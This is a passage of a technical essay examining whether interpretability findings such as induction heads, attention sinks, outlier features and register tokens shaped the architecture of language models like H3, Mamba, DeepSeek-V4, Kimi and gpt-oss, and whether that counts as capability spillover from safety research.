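The second headline change concerns the residual stream. Instead of one running total, an earlier design called hyper-connections keeps several side by side (four in DeepSeek-V4) and learns how to mix them at each layer:

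new totals = *B* × old totals + the layer's output, shared out among the totals

*B* is the mixing matrix. DeepSeek's engineers found that training often became numerically unstable when they stacked many of these layers. They now require *B* to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to add up to one. The old totals' contribution to each new total is then a weighted average, so mixing cannot amplify the signal however many layers there are. DeepSeek calls the result manifold-constrained hyper-connections.

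DeepSeek's widened residual stream is the most obvious candidate for a design that grew out of the way interpretability researchers talk about transformers. DeepSeek's engineers write of expanding "the width of the residual stream", and OpenAI also uses the term "residual stream" in the gpt-oss card. Picturing a stream may make it easier to think of widening it. But DeepSeek justifies the constraint on numerical stability grounds and cites work on hyper-connections for the design, so the shared vocabulary is the only visible link to interpretability.

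Muon, the third headline change, is a rule for adjusting the weights during training. DeepSeek's engineers chose it because it makes models learn faster and training more stable, so the table could also list it under stability. Moonshot had used a version of Muon in *Kimi K2* (2025) and added a technique called QK-clip to deal with unstable training. DeepSeek's engineers say they don't need QK-clip because rescaling the queries and keys already keeps attention scores from growing too large.

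Efficiency is also the main motive in Kimi Linear. Three of every four layers use linear attention, which replaces the growing store of keys and values with a fixed-size memory that the model updates at every token. Zhang and colleagues report up to 75% less memory for keys and values and up to six times faster generation with a context of a million tokens.

The engineers chose the ratio of three linear-attention layers to one full-attention layer by experiment, without needing to know what any layer was doing. *Kimi Linear* reports a validation perplexity of 5.65 with that ratio, 5.66 with equal numbers of the two kinds of layer, 5.70 with seven to one, and 5.77 with full attention throughout. These differences are small.

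Moonshot bases one of its choices on a theoretical argument. Earlier linear attention used one forgetting rate for each head. Moonshot's engineers show that forgetting plays a similar mathematical role to rotary embeddings, which rotate different parts of a vector at different speeds. They conclude that each vector entry should have its own forgetting rate. This explanation of why the architecture works may well be good, but it starts from the equations and not from anything found inside a trained model.

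The newest releases follow the same pattern. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar mixture of linear and full attention in a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The mixture beat a standard transformer on eight of nine benchmarks, and its designers chose it even though, they caution, the results don't isolate which component caused each improvement. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's engineers keep the 128-token windows of the earlier MiMo model and again give stability as the reason for the ordinary first layer.

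The benefit that Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports from its two main architectural changes is greater scaling efficiency, although it also says they "improve information flow across sequence length and model depth", which sounds like a claim about internals. The improvement over Kimi K2 is about 2.5 times, and better training and data also contributed to it. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Sebastian Raschka reads most of the new components as ways to make the model cheaper to run. He notes one exception, attention residuals, which let layers draw selectively on the outputs of earlier ones. They add about 4% to the cost of training and 2% to the cost of use, and produce a small but consistent improvement in scores.

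### Where sinks and outliers appear

Interpretability appears in all four reports in the tally, since each mentions attention sinks. The reports differ considerably in how much of their reasoning depends on these mentions.

Xiaomi's engineers give the best evidence that the softmax bias matters. They trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter model and compared them on standard tests:

| Test | Full attention throughout | 128-token windows, no bias | 128-token windows, with bias |
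|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.3 | 54.9 | 58.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 54.7 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 53.2 | 52.8 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.2 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.5 | 8.9 | 10.3 |

Short attention windows lowered computing costs but hurt most scores when used without the bias. Adding the bias let the cheaper model outscore the more expensive one on all five tests. If the finding about attention sinks led to the bias, as seems likely, it made these savings possible without the drop in scores.

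But Xiaomi's engineers got the bias from the finding only indirectly. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* says that they followed gpt-oss. It cites four papers on sinks as background, only to note that the theory remains an active area of research, and then describes the empirical comparison that was Xiaomi's reason for using the bias.

DeepSeek's engineers also cite OpenAI, together with Xiao and colleagues, for what they call "the trick of attention sink", which lets each head's attention weights add up to less than one, even to nearly zero. They report no comparison with and without the trick. Three of the four models use the softmax bias, but two of the three developers took at least part of the design from the first, so these are not three independent uses of a finding.

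Kimi Linear adds a gate that can reduce the output of each attention head. It mentions in half a sentence, citing earlier work, that the gate alleviates attention sinks. Most of the discussion is about scores, which the gate barely changes. Removing it raised validation perplexity from 5.65 to 5.67, while replacing its function with Swish, the one used in SwiGLU, raised perplexity to 5.81.

"Outlier" is the only other search term with substantial results. While training DeepSeek-V4, the engineers encountered loss spikes, sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. They then noticed that the spikes always occurred with outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers, and that the mechanism that assigns tokens to experts seemed to make the outliers worse.

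The engineers found two remedies. One is to choose experts using a slightly older copy of the network's parameters. This slows training by about 20% while it is active, so the system switches it on only after a spike. The other is to limit the values inside SwiGLU, keeping one expansion between −10 and 10 and capping the other at 10. The engineers say they don't fully understand why either works.

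Under the broad definition, this arguably counts as drawing on an interpretability finding, because DeepSeek's engineers looked at activations inside a network, learned something about them, and changed the design in response. Many interpretability researchers would call it debugging. Which label is used doesn't matter for capability spillover, because the engineers did the work to make their own model train properly.

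The limits on SwiGLU also show how the reasons for a design choice can get lost. DeepSeek's engineers cite the gpt-oss card for the limits, but in that card OpenAI mentions them in a footnote and calls its version of SwiGLU "unconventional" without explaining further. OpenAI may have seen the same outliers, but readers can't tell from the card.

The architecture sections do not discuss induction heads or massive activations. The closest they come is a small test in *Kimi Linear*, multi-query associative recall. The model reads a list of pairs, such as B and 0 or G and 5, and then must give the number paired with each letter. Induction heads are well suited to this kind of lookup.

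Moonshot's engineers trained two-layer models on this exercise and two others, and their version of linear attention was the most accurate on all three. This could count as a design test if the exercise came from the finding about induction heads, but they say they used it because performance on it correlates strongly with language modelling performance. They also present the results as confirmation of a design they already had, so it is unclear whether the exercise changed any decision.

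### What the reports leave out

The reports give no reason for 11 of the 38 changes, most of them older ones. Developers explain what is new in their model but say little about practices that are already standard. An audit of recent reports is therefore better evidence of why engineers make new changes than of why the standard design looks as it does.

A design choice attributed to "earlier practice" can also originate in an interpretability finding. OpenAI says it used alternating attention windows in gpt-oss because GPT-3 had them. GPT-3's developers took the idea from a 2019 paper on sparse transformers by Rewon Child and colleagues, who had plotted the attention maps of a 128-layer image model. Most layers attended to only a few positions, which suggested that they didn't need full attention. Under the broad definition, this is a finding about internals, and it preceded the sparse design.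 Tracing every citation back this far would probably raise the count above two, though much of the increase would come from engineers studying their own models.

Developers may also think of a reason after they see the results. Xiaomi's engineers expected some trade-off from very short windows, but windows of 128 tokens worked much better on long texts than windows of 512. On one test of finding information in long conversations, the model scored 34.4 with the shorter windows and 19.6 with the longer ones. The engineers suggest that short windows force a clean division of labour, in which some layers handle nearby text and leave distant text to the full-attention layers. They label this a hypothesis, though a less careful report could have presented it as the motive for the design. Interpretability researchers could test it, since it is a claim about what the layers compute, but Xiaomi's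 engineers offer no measurements of the layers in support.

The sample is small, and all four models have public weights. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, its engineers still ranked it behind two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers of closed models disclose very little about architecture. OpenAI left GPT-4's architecture out of its 2023 report, citing competition and safety. Anthropic, which has one of the best-known interpretability teams, does not publish its models' architectures. It may therefore be hardest to tell how much interpretability findings are used at the companies best placed to use them.

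## Cases in which the interpretability finding came first

Researchers who introduce an architecture in a dedicated paper usually explain where the idea came from more fully than companies do in model reports. Several name interpretability as an inspiration, and the best-documented case begins with induction heads.

### Two exercises based on induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives safety as the reason for studying how transformers work inside. If its finding helped engineers build better models, that benefit would count as capability spillover from safety research.

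An induction head relies on an attention head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the next position. The induction head can then attend to a token whose predecessor matches the current token, and copy that token. In a text that contains "Harry Potter", this lets the model follow a later "Harry" with "Potter".

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In-context learning suddenly improved at the point in training when induction heads formed, and removing these heads from small models made it much worse. For large models they had only correlational evidence, and they called the overall case preliminary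 and indirect.

Their paper came out in March 2022. Nine months later, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used the finding to improve state space models, an alternative to the transformer. The resulting design, H3, soon became some AI safety researchers' standard example of spillover from interpretability into model engineering.

A state space model reads a text one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a memory of fixed size, called the state:

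new state = *A* × old state + *B* × current token

output = *C* × new state + *D* × current token

*A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are matrices. Because the state doesn't grow, the model can generate long texts with little compute. The compute needed to process *N* tokens grows roughly as *N* log *N*, compared with *N*² for attention. But on language, state space models were often several points of perplexity worse than transformers.

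To find out which abilities were missing, Fu and colleagues trained two-layer models on two exercises "inspired by" the work on induction heads. In the induction head exercise, a special marker appears among random letters. When it appears again at the end, the model must give the letter that followed it the first time. The other exercise, associative recall, is a simpler form of the lookup test that Moonshot used for Kimi Linear, with a single question at the end. For example, after the pairs a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1, the model is given the letter a and must answer 2.

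| Model | Induction head exercise (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded from the failures of the existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, that such models could neither remember a token that follows a particular event nor compare tokens at different points in a text.

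The associative recall exercise is older than the work on induction heads. Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for it, and *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) traces the underlying idea back to 1969. Induction heads gave people a reason to think the exercise mattered for language models. Arora and colleagues write that designers adopted it as a tool because earlier work had linked it to in-context learning, and they cite the two induction head papers for that link. They were in a good position to know, since two of them had helped to design H3 and a third had led the work on its successor.

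### What H3 changed

An H3 layer combines two state space memories. As in attention, it computes a query *Q*, a key *K* and a value *V* for each token:

output = *Q* × long memory(short memory(*K*) × *V*)

Here × multiplies entry by entry. The short memory shifts its contents by one place at every token, so it always holds the last few keys. The long memory can keep something for the rest of the text.

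In the earlier example, when the layer reaches 2, its short memory still holds the key of the previous token, a. Multiplying that key by the value of 2 stores 2 in the part of the long memory that belongs to a. When a appears again at the end of the text, its query retrieves the 2.

This works much like a pair of attention heads in an induction circuit. The short memory does the job of the earlier head, which passes on information about the previous token, and the multiplications do the matching. Fu and colleagues draw this connection in their sketch of how attention could solve associative recall, where the first attention layer approximates the same shifting operation.

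Fu, Dao and colleagues (2023) write in a blog post that the H3 layer was "designed explicitly to solve associative recall". The interpretability finding came first, and they say that the exercises motivated the design, so H3 qualifies for the *source* grade. H3 also took its queries, keys, values and multiplications from linear attention, which was already a few years old.

### How much of the gain came from the finding

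Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text, using the same settings and 50 billion tokens for each.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 became known because the pure model came within 0.4 perplexity points of the transformer, and a hybrid with two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0 points.

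The other hybrid makes the second result weaker evidence for interpretability. Gated State Spaces did barely better than guessing on the induction head exercise, but with two attention layers it beat the transformer by 0.8 points. H3 led Gated State Spaces by 3.0 points without attention and by only 0.2 with it. The attention layers can presumably do the recall in either hybrid, so it matters much less whether the other layers can do it too. The blog post's table omits the Gated State Spaces hybrid. One comparison at one small size isn't conclusive, but it matters because the models that companies later released were hybrids.

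Pure H3 also did poorly on the ability the exercises were meant to represent. With three worked examples in the prompt, the 125-million-parameter version averaged 43.9 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. OPT, a transformer of the same size, averaged 47.9, and the H3 hybrid averaged 53.7.

A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer. But the speedup comes from the fixed-size state, which state space models had before anyone tested them for induction.

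### Hyena and an exercise that was too easy

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, a group that overlapped with H3's, generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy* (February 2023). They replaced H3's memories with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over the whole preceding text. A convolution's weights depend on how far back each token is, not on which token it is, so Hyena also multiplies the results by quantities computed from the text.

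The designers of Hyena, a replacement for attention, chose its design with the help of tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", including recall and induction. From these they identified three properties of attention to reproduce: its operation depends on the input, its parameter count doesn't grow with the length of the text, and it can connect tokens at any distance. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, it ran 100 times as fast as optimised attention.

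The match did not hold up in a later comparison. Arora and colleagues trained 17 models of five kinds on the same data, and attention still performed better. At about 360 million parameters, a strong transformer with rotary embeddings and SwiGLU reached a perplexity of 9.44, compared with 10.07 for Hyena and 10.38 for H3.

They next sorted the models' predictions by type. One type was tokens that completed a pair seen earlier in the same text but rare in the training data. These tokens made up only 6.4% of the total but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and the alternatives. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters outperformed a Hyena model 20 times its size.

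Hyena and H3 were bad at recall in real text, although they had solved the recall exercises almost perfectly. The exercises were too easy because each text contained only one question, always at the same position, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens. Arora and colleagues replaced them with multi-query associative recall, which has many questions per text at varying positions and a large vocabulary. To solve it, a model that uses convolutions with fixed weights has to be wider as the text gets longer, unlike a model that uses attention.

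Arora and colleagues' result supports the interpretability researchers on one point, since recalling earlier text seems to be a large part of what attention contributes. But it suggests that the interpretability finding was not indispensable, because Arora and colleagues located the weakness by examining predictions, without looking inside any model. Engineers who had never heard of induction heads could have done the same, though perhaps they would have taken longer to think of it.

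Another reason for caution about such exercises is that their results can depend on the learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training). *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) reports that Mamba, the state space model that Orgad and colleagues cite as a case of influence, can solve associative recall with a single layer, but only with a well-chosen learning rate. Fu and colleagues used one learning rate for every model in their exercises. Some of the failures that motivated H3 may therefore have been due to poor tuning, although nobody appears to have checked this for the two older models.

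### Mamba's mixed ancestry

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, kept the general layout of H3 and changed its memory. In earlier state space models, the matrices that control the state are the same for every token. Mamba computes some of them from the current token, which lets it decide what to remember. In the simplest case, the rule is

new state = (1 − *g*) × old state + *g* × current token

where *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. When *g* is close to 0 the model ignores the token, and when it is close to 1 the model forgets what came before.

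Gu and Dao write that they designed this mechanism from "intuition based on important synthetic tasks such as selective copy and induction heads". In selective copying, a model must reproduce certain tokens in order while ignoring irrelevant ones scattered among them. The H3 layout scored 57.0% on this task with its original memory and 99.7% with the new one. On the induction heads task, Mamba trained on texts of 256 tokens and answered perfectly on texts of about a million. None of the other models succeeded beyond twice the training length.

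Mamba's gains on real language were larger than H3's. The version of Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3% on six standard tests, compared with 59.1% for Pythia, a transformer of the same size, and 58.0% for the H3 hybrid of about that size. Mamba also generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

Orgad and colleagues are therefore right that induction heads influenced Mamba's design, and the designers' own words justify the source grade. But interpretability was only one influence. Selective copying, a variant of an older memory test, did not come from interpretability. Gu and Dao also took the exact form of their mechanism from the gates of recurrent neural networks, a much older family of language models, and they name two such networks among the models most closely related to Mamba.

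The main obstacle to this kind of memory had been speed. Earlier designers kept the matrices constant because the result could then be computed quickly, although some had already tried letting them vary. Gu and Dao needed a new algorithm, fitted to the way graphics chips move data, to make the varying version practical, and the research on induction heads did not contribute to that algorithm.

Tri Dao worked on H3, Hyena and Mamba, and Albert Gu advised on H3's architecture, so the three are also not independent cases. They show that one circle of researchers kept building on a finding, which is weaker evidence about model engineers in general than three separate teams doing so would be.

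### What the released hybrids credit

Some released models use Mamba layers. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes a family of models from the chip company NVIDIA with up to 56 billion parameters. The largest has 54 feed-forward layers, 54 layers of Mamba-2 (a later version of Mamba), and only 10 attention layers. It beat Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on 16 of 17 tests, and NVIDIA measured up to three times the speed of comparable transformers on long inputs.

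NVIDIA's engineers say they were "motivated by improving inference efficiency". They credit Mamba-2 for the layers and don't mention induction heads or H3 when explaining the architecture. They made about 8% of the layers attention layers because an earlier study had suggested that share.

That study, *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), tested its models partly on recall. One test, Phonebook, requires a model to copy the right entry from a long list in its prompt. The hybrid and the transformer both did this almost perfectly on texts as long as those they had trained on. Concern about recall therefore remained part of the case for hybrids, but by then it no longer needed support from interpretability.

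Nemotron-H may contain an uncredited part of H3's design. H3's short memory is nearly the same as a short convolution over the last few tokens, and Gu and Dao based Mamba's block on H3's. Nemotron-H's Mamba-2 layers still contain such a convolution, with a window of four tokens. If this convolution comes from H3, NVIDIA's models contain a component that H3's designers introduced to perform half the function of an induction circuit. The link is only partial, since local convolutions were a standard component long before H3.

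The hybrids of 2026 are no more explicit, since Alibaba and Moonshot justify their main changes by results and efficiency.

Researchers who design new layers still regularly use the recall exercise. *Log-Linear Attention* (2025) calls multi-query associative recall "a standard diagnostic benchmark". *Kernelized Linear Attention* (July 2026) used a demanding version to compare two ways of controlling a layer's output. The model reads up to 1,024 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and must then answer a question about every pair. On the longest texts, one method got 57.2% of the answers right, while the other got 33.5% and used about four times as much memory.

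*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic attempt to choose designs this way. It assembles a set of small exercises, each of which takes minutes to train, and uses them to decide which architectures to test at full scale. The exercises include recall, selective copying and compression, in which a model must squeeze a random sequence into a single token and then reconstruct it. The compression exercise comes directly from interpretability research, which had found that early layers often gather information from several tokens into one so that a feed-forward layer can decode it.

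The researchers then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Architectures that did well on the exercises also tended to have lower perplexity at scale, especially among architectures of the same type. The best new hybrids achieved up to 20% lower perplexity than the strongest existing designs for the same compute. This is a clear example of a *design test*, because the researchers used the exercises to choose which candidates went forward.

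### Outlier features and 8-bit models

Compression is a case with much wider adoption and a simpler history. Engineers often shrink a finished model by storing its numbers less precisely, which is called quantization. An 8-bit format can represent the whole numbers from −127 to 127, so the engineer picks a scale that fits the largest entry in a vector. If the largest entry is 2, the values that can be stored are about 0.016 apart, and an entry of 0.2 is stored almost unchanged. If one entry is 60, they are about 0.47 apart, and the 0.2 becomes zero. A single outlier can therefore erase most of the information in a vector. NVIDIA's engineers describe the same trade-off in the 8-bit training of Nemotron-H, where the scale preserves the largest value and very small values become zero.

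By 2021, researchers had noticed such outliers in BERT, an early transformer for analysing text. Olga Kovaleva and colleagues showed that disabling a tiny number of unusually large parameters badly degraded the model's performance. In the same year, Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues, who wanted to quantize BERT, found that outliers made some attention heads more likely to attend to a separator token, a pattern closely related to attention sinks.

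Tim Dettmers and colleagues extended this to large language models in August 2022. They found that once models reached about 6.7 billion parameters, outliers appeared in every layer, always in the same few vector entries. Setting those entries to zero made perplexity several times worse, while removing the same number of random entries made almost no difference. Their method, LLM.int8(), therefore multiplies the few outlier entries in 16-bit precision and everything else, more than 99.9% of the values, in 8-bit. This halved the memory needed to run models of up to 175 billion parameters without measurable loss of quality.

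The method soon became available in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is so widely used for running language models that this counts as mainstream adoption. Later techniques also address outliers. SmoothQuant, from November 2022, for example, rescales the network so that the weights absorb some of the outliers' size. Outliers influence architecture too. In their work on hybrid design, Poli and colleagues remark that many small changes to activation functions and biases serve to reduce outliers or improve numerical stability and have little to do with better scaling.

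The finding is plainly a source for LLM.int8(), and the ablation meets even the stricter definition, which requires an interpretability result to support a causal claim. But Dettmers and colleagues looked inside the models in order to compress them, so the result isn't spillover. The finding also made only a limited counterfactual difference, because anyone who tried to quantize a large model would have run into the errors and probably traced them to the largest numbers, as Bondarenko and colleagues had already done on a smaller scale.

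### Register tokens

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and treats each one as a token. In September 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues at Meta and the French institute Inria reported that in several of these models, a small share of the tokens had far larger vectors than the rest. These tokens mostly came from parts of the image with little detail, such as a plain background. Simple classifiers trained on their vectors could recover little about the square itself but a good deal about the image as a whole. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the models were using uninformative squares as scratch space.

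"Vision Transformers Need Registers" reports that large vision transformers stored information about the whole image in a few image tokens, whose vectors became oversized. The fix was to add a few extra tokens, called registers, to hold that information, and to discard them at the end. With registers, the oversized vectors disappeared from the image tokens and the attention maps became much cleaner. Classification scores improved slightly if at all, while methods that use a model's internal maps to find objects benefited more.

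The finding and the design appear in the same paper, and the designers present the registers as a remedy for what they found, so this is another case in which the finding was the source of the design. Meta soon released versions of its image model DINOv2 with registers, and its successor, DINOv3, has four of them as standard. Other developers build on both models as general-purpose components for computer vision. As with quantization, though, the finding came from model builders who were studying their own models in order to improve them.

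### Scaling laws and early exit

Bereska and Gavves list three kinds of exception to their view that interpretability has had little effect on capabilities. Architectures inspired by induction heads are a genuine exception, since the designers of H3 and Hyena confirm the influence. The evidence for the other two is weaker.

In their 2022 work on scaling laws, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, for a fixed amount of computation, developers should increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. The result changed how companies train language models, but like other scaling laws, it came from comparing the scores of trained models, in this case more than 400.

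The remaining example is an efficiency gain that Bereska and Gavves describe as inspired by the logit lens. The logit lens shows what a transformer would predict if it stopped early. It takes the vector from an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally converts the last layer's output into probabilities. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in August 2020 and showed that the right answer often emerges well before the last layer.

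The work they credit to it is by Tal Schuster and colleagues, who published a method for language models in 2022 called Confident Adaptive Language Modeling. It stops computing a token as soon as the intermediate prediction is reliable enough, and it can generate text up to three times as fast. (Bereska and Gavves also cite this work among the architectures inspired by induction heads, which is probably a slip, because it is about skipping layers.)

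Early exit clearly resembles the logit lens, but it is older. Surat Teerapittayanon and colleagues added early exits to image networks in 2016. In 2019, about ten months before the logit lens appeared, Maha Elbayad and colleagues trained a translation transformer to make predictions at every layer and to choose how many layers to use for each token. The logit lens could have encouraged later teams by showing that ordinary models settle on many answers early, but it can't have been the source of the idea.

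### Grades for the cases

| Case | Finding | Design | Grade | Use in widely used models or toolkits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | Induction heads, 2021–22 | December 2022 | Source, along with linear attention | None apparent, except possibly through Mamba |
| Hyena | Induction heads | February 2023 | Design test, and arguably source | None apparent among language models |
| Mamba | Induction heads | December 2023 | Source, along with selective copying and older gates | Yes, in hybrids such as Nemotron-H |
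| Exercises for screening hybrids | Induction heads and token compression | March 2024 | Design test | Common in research, unclear in released models |
| Share of attention layers in Nemotron-H | None cited | 2025 | None, since the engineers followed an earlier comparison | Yes |
| LLM.int8() | Outlier features, 2021–22 | August 2022 | Source, but not spillover | Yes |
| Register tokens | Oversized vectors, 2023 | September 2023 | Source, but not spillover | Yes, in vision models |
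| Compute-optimal scaling | None | 2022 | None, since no interpretability finding was involved | Yes |
| Early exit | Logit lens, 2020 | 2016–19 | Independent discovery | None apparent |

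## Attention sinks, the finding most visible in released models

Of all the findings about the inside of language models, the attention sink shows up most clearly in released ones. OpenAI, Xiaomi and DeepSeek have all changed the softmax in their models' attention heads in a way that deals with it. The steps in its history are also well dated, so we can ask at each one whether people were trying to understand networks or to solve an engineering problem.

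### Why a head needs somewhere to put its attention

Suppose an attention head links pronouns to the names they stand for. Most tokens aren't pronouns, so the head has nothing useful to add at those positions. Ordinary softmax makes it add something anyway, because the attention weights always sum to one. Lowering all the scores equally doesn't help, since only the differences between them matter. Three scores of 0 give each token 33% of the weight, and so do three scores of −10.

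Trained models get around this by giving the unwanted weight to a token with a very small value vector, so that the head's output is close to zero. In language models this is usually the first token, which every later token can attend to. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads.

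The softmax bias gives heads another way to do nothing, by adding one term to the denominator:

*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) ÷ (exp(*b*) + Σ exp(*s*ₖ))

Here *a*ⱼ is the weight of token *j*, the *s* are the scores, and *b* is a number that each head learns in training. If *b* is 3, exp(*b*) is about 20, and three tokens with scores of 0 get about 4% each, or 13% in total. The other 87% goes to no token. The head can still attend strongly to a token with a high score. A fourth token with a score of 6 would get about 95% of the weight, compared with 99% under ordinary softmax. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so it has 2,304 of these learned numbers among its 117 billion parameters.

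### From BERT's separators to gpt-oss

Kevin Clark and colleagues described the behaviour in 2019, before it was called an attention sink. They wanted to know what BERT's attention heads had learned about language, and had no engineering aim. They found that many heads put most of their attention on separator tokens, and that changing how much attention the separators got barely affected the model's output. They suggested that a head attends to separators as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, when its usual function doesn't apply.

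A form of the remedy has been available for about as long as the finding. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks, has had an attention option called "add_zero_attn" since 2019, four years before anyone named the attention sink. The chip company Cerebras offers an adapted version, and its documentation describes the option as adding zeros to the keys and values. A key made of zeros gets a score of 0 from every query, which adds exp(0), or 1, to the softmax denominator, while a value made of zeros adds nothing to the output. The option is therefore equivalent to the softmax bias with *b* fixed at 0. It is off by default, and the documentation gives no reason for turning it on.

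Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), working at the chip company Qualcomm, wanted transformers that could run on 8-bit numbers, but outliers prevented this. In *Quantizable Transformers*, they looked inside BERT to find where the outliers came from. More than 97% of the outliers they recorded in two of its last layers occurred at separators, full stops and commas. The attention head connected with the worst-affected vector entry gave nearly all its weight to these tokens, whose values were small.

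Bondarenko and colleagues credited the no-op reading to earlier analyses of BERT, including Clark's, and used it to explain the outliers. To do nothing, a head has to give almost no weight to any informative token. Softmax produces weights that small only when the scores differ greatly, and the network creates those differences by making a few vector entries very large. Since softmax never outputs exactly zero, training keeps increasing those entries.

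They derived two designs from this explanation. One stretches the softmax weights slightly and clips them, so a weight can be exactly zero. The other multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the current token. In one test, converting an ordinary BERT to 8 bits raised its perplexity from 4.49 to about 1,300. With the best clipping settings, perplexity rose from 4.41 to 4.55. Both designs clearly came from the finding, but as with LLM.int8(), this isn't spillover.

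A month later Evan Miller published a blog post, "Attention Is Off By One", which proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator, equivalent to setting *b* = 0 in the formula above. Miller was also worried about outliers and compression, and pointed to the Qualcomm results, but had no experiments of his own.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the name in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted chatbots to handle text of unlimited length. Keeping only the most recent keys and values saves memory, but models broke down as soon as the first tokens dropped out. For one Llama 2 model, perplexity rose above 5,000. Keeping the first four tokens brought it back to 5.4, and replacing them with line breaks worked nearly as well, so the content of these tokens hardly mattered. With this fix, models could process texts of up to 4 million tokens without further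 training. Xiao and colleagues also trained small models with Miller's softmax and found that they still relied partly on the first tokens. Adding a dedicated sink token to the start of every training text worked better.

Most of the explanation came after these practical uses. In February 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues described massive activations, entries thousands of times larger than normal that occur mostly on the same tokens as sinks. When they trained a small model with an extra learned key and value in each head, which PyTorch also had an option for, the massive activations did not appear. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) observed that engineers were already using sinks for streaming, faster inference and quantization without understanding them well. They trained models of up to a billion parameters with an attention function whose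 weights need not sum to one, and no sinks formed. This is good evidence that the sum-to-one rule is at least part of the cause.

| Date | Step | Immediate aim |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Clark and colleagues on BERT's separators | Understanding |
| 2019 | PyTorch's zero-attention option | Not documented |
| June 2023 | Bondarenko and colleagues' clipping and gate | Compression |
| July 2023 | Miller's added 1 | Compression |
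| September 2023 | Xiao and colleagues' retained first tokens | Very long texts |
| February 2024 | Sun and colleagues on massive activations | Understanding |
| October 2024 | Gu and colleagues on when sinks emerge | Understanding |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's learned bias in gpt-oss | Letting heads ignore every token |
| January 2026 | Xiaomi's use of it in MiMo-V2-Flash | Better scores with short attention windows |

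Su and colleagues find a similar order in more than 210 papers on attention sinks. Researchers began using sinks in 2023, explaining them in 2024 and systematically removing them in 2025. The explanations may have encouraged the later designs, but the main remedies were available by the end of 2023. The people who proposed those remedies had mostly looked inside models to get something else working.

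### What the finding added to the softmax bias

OpenAI's version is Miller's formula with a learned number instead of a fixed one. OpenAI cites both Miller and Xiao without saying which mattered more. MIT HAN Lab, where Xiao worked, wrote in the week of the release that the lab's mechanism was now in OpenAI's latest models. The connection is plausible, but the lab has an interest in claiming it, and OpenAI's formula is closer to the option that Xiao and colleagues tested and liked less.

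Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) write in *Affine-Scaled Attention* that the bias reportedly improves training stability in gpt-oss, a benefit that OpenAI's architecture section doesn't mention. Their own measurements suggest that the bias only partly fixes attention sinks. It reduced the weight on the first token, but much remained, probably because *b* doesn't change with the text.

The bias is probably most useful in layers with short attention windows. Once a text is longer than the window, the first token, which usually serves as the sink, drops out of view. This broke the streaming models, and it may be why Xiaomi's windowed model did so much better with the bias. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, mixing short windows with full attention cuts both the stored keys and values and the attention computation nearly sixfold on long texts. On three sets of hard reasoning problems,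 the windowed model with the bias averaged 46.3, compared with 42.4 for full attention, though Xiaomi's engineers didn't run that test without the bias.

PyTorch users already had a version of the device in 2019, so the finding supplied only a reason to turn it on. Xiaomi's comparison required no theory of attention, and an engineer could have run something like it years earlier. Apparently none of the developers of well-known language models did, or at least none published it, which suggests that the work on sinks led developers to adopt the device sooner. It could easily have been a couple of years sooner, but this is hard to say because short windows also became more attractive over that period as developers wanted to process longer texts. None of the people in the table gave AI safety as the purpose of this work, so even a large contribution would be little evidence of spillover from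 safety research.

### A gate found by comparing variants

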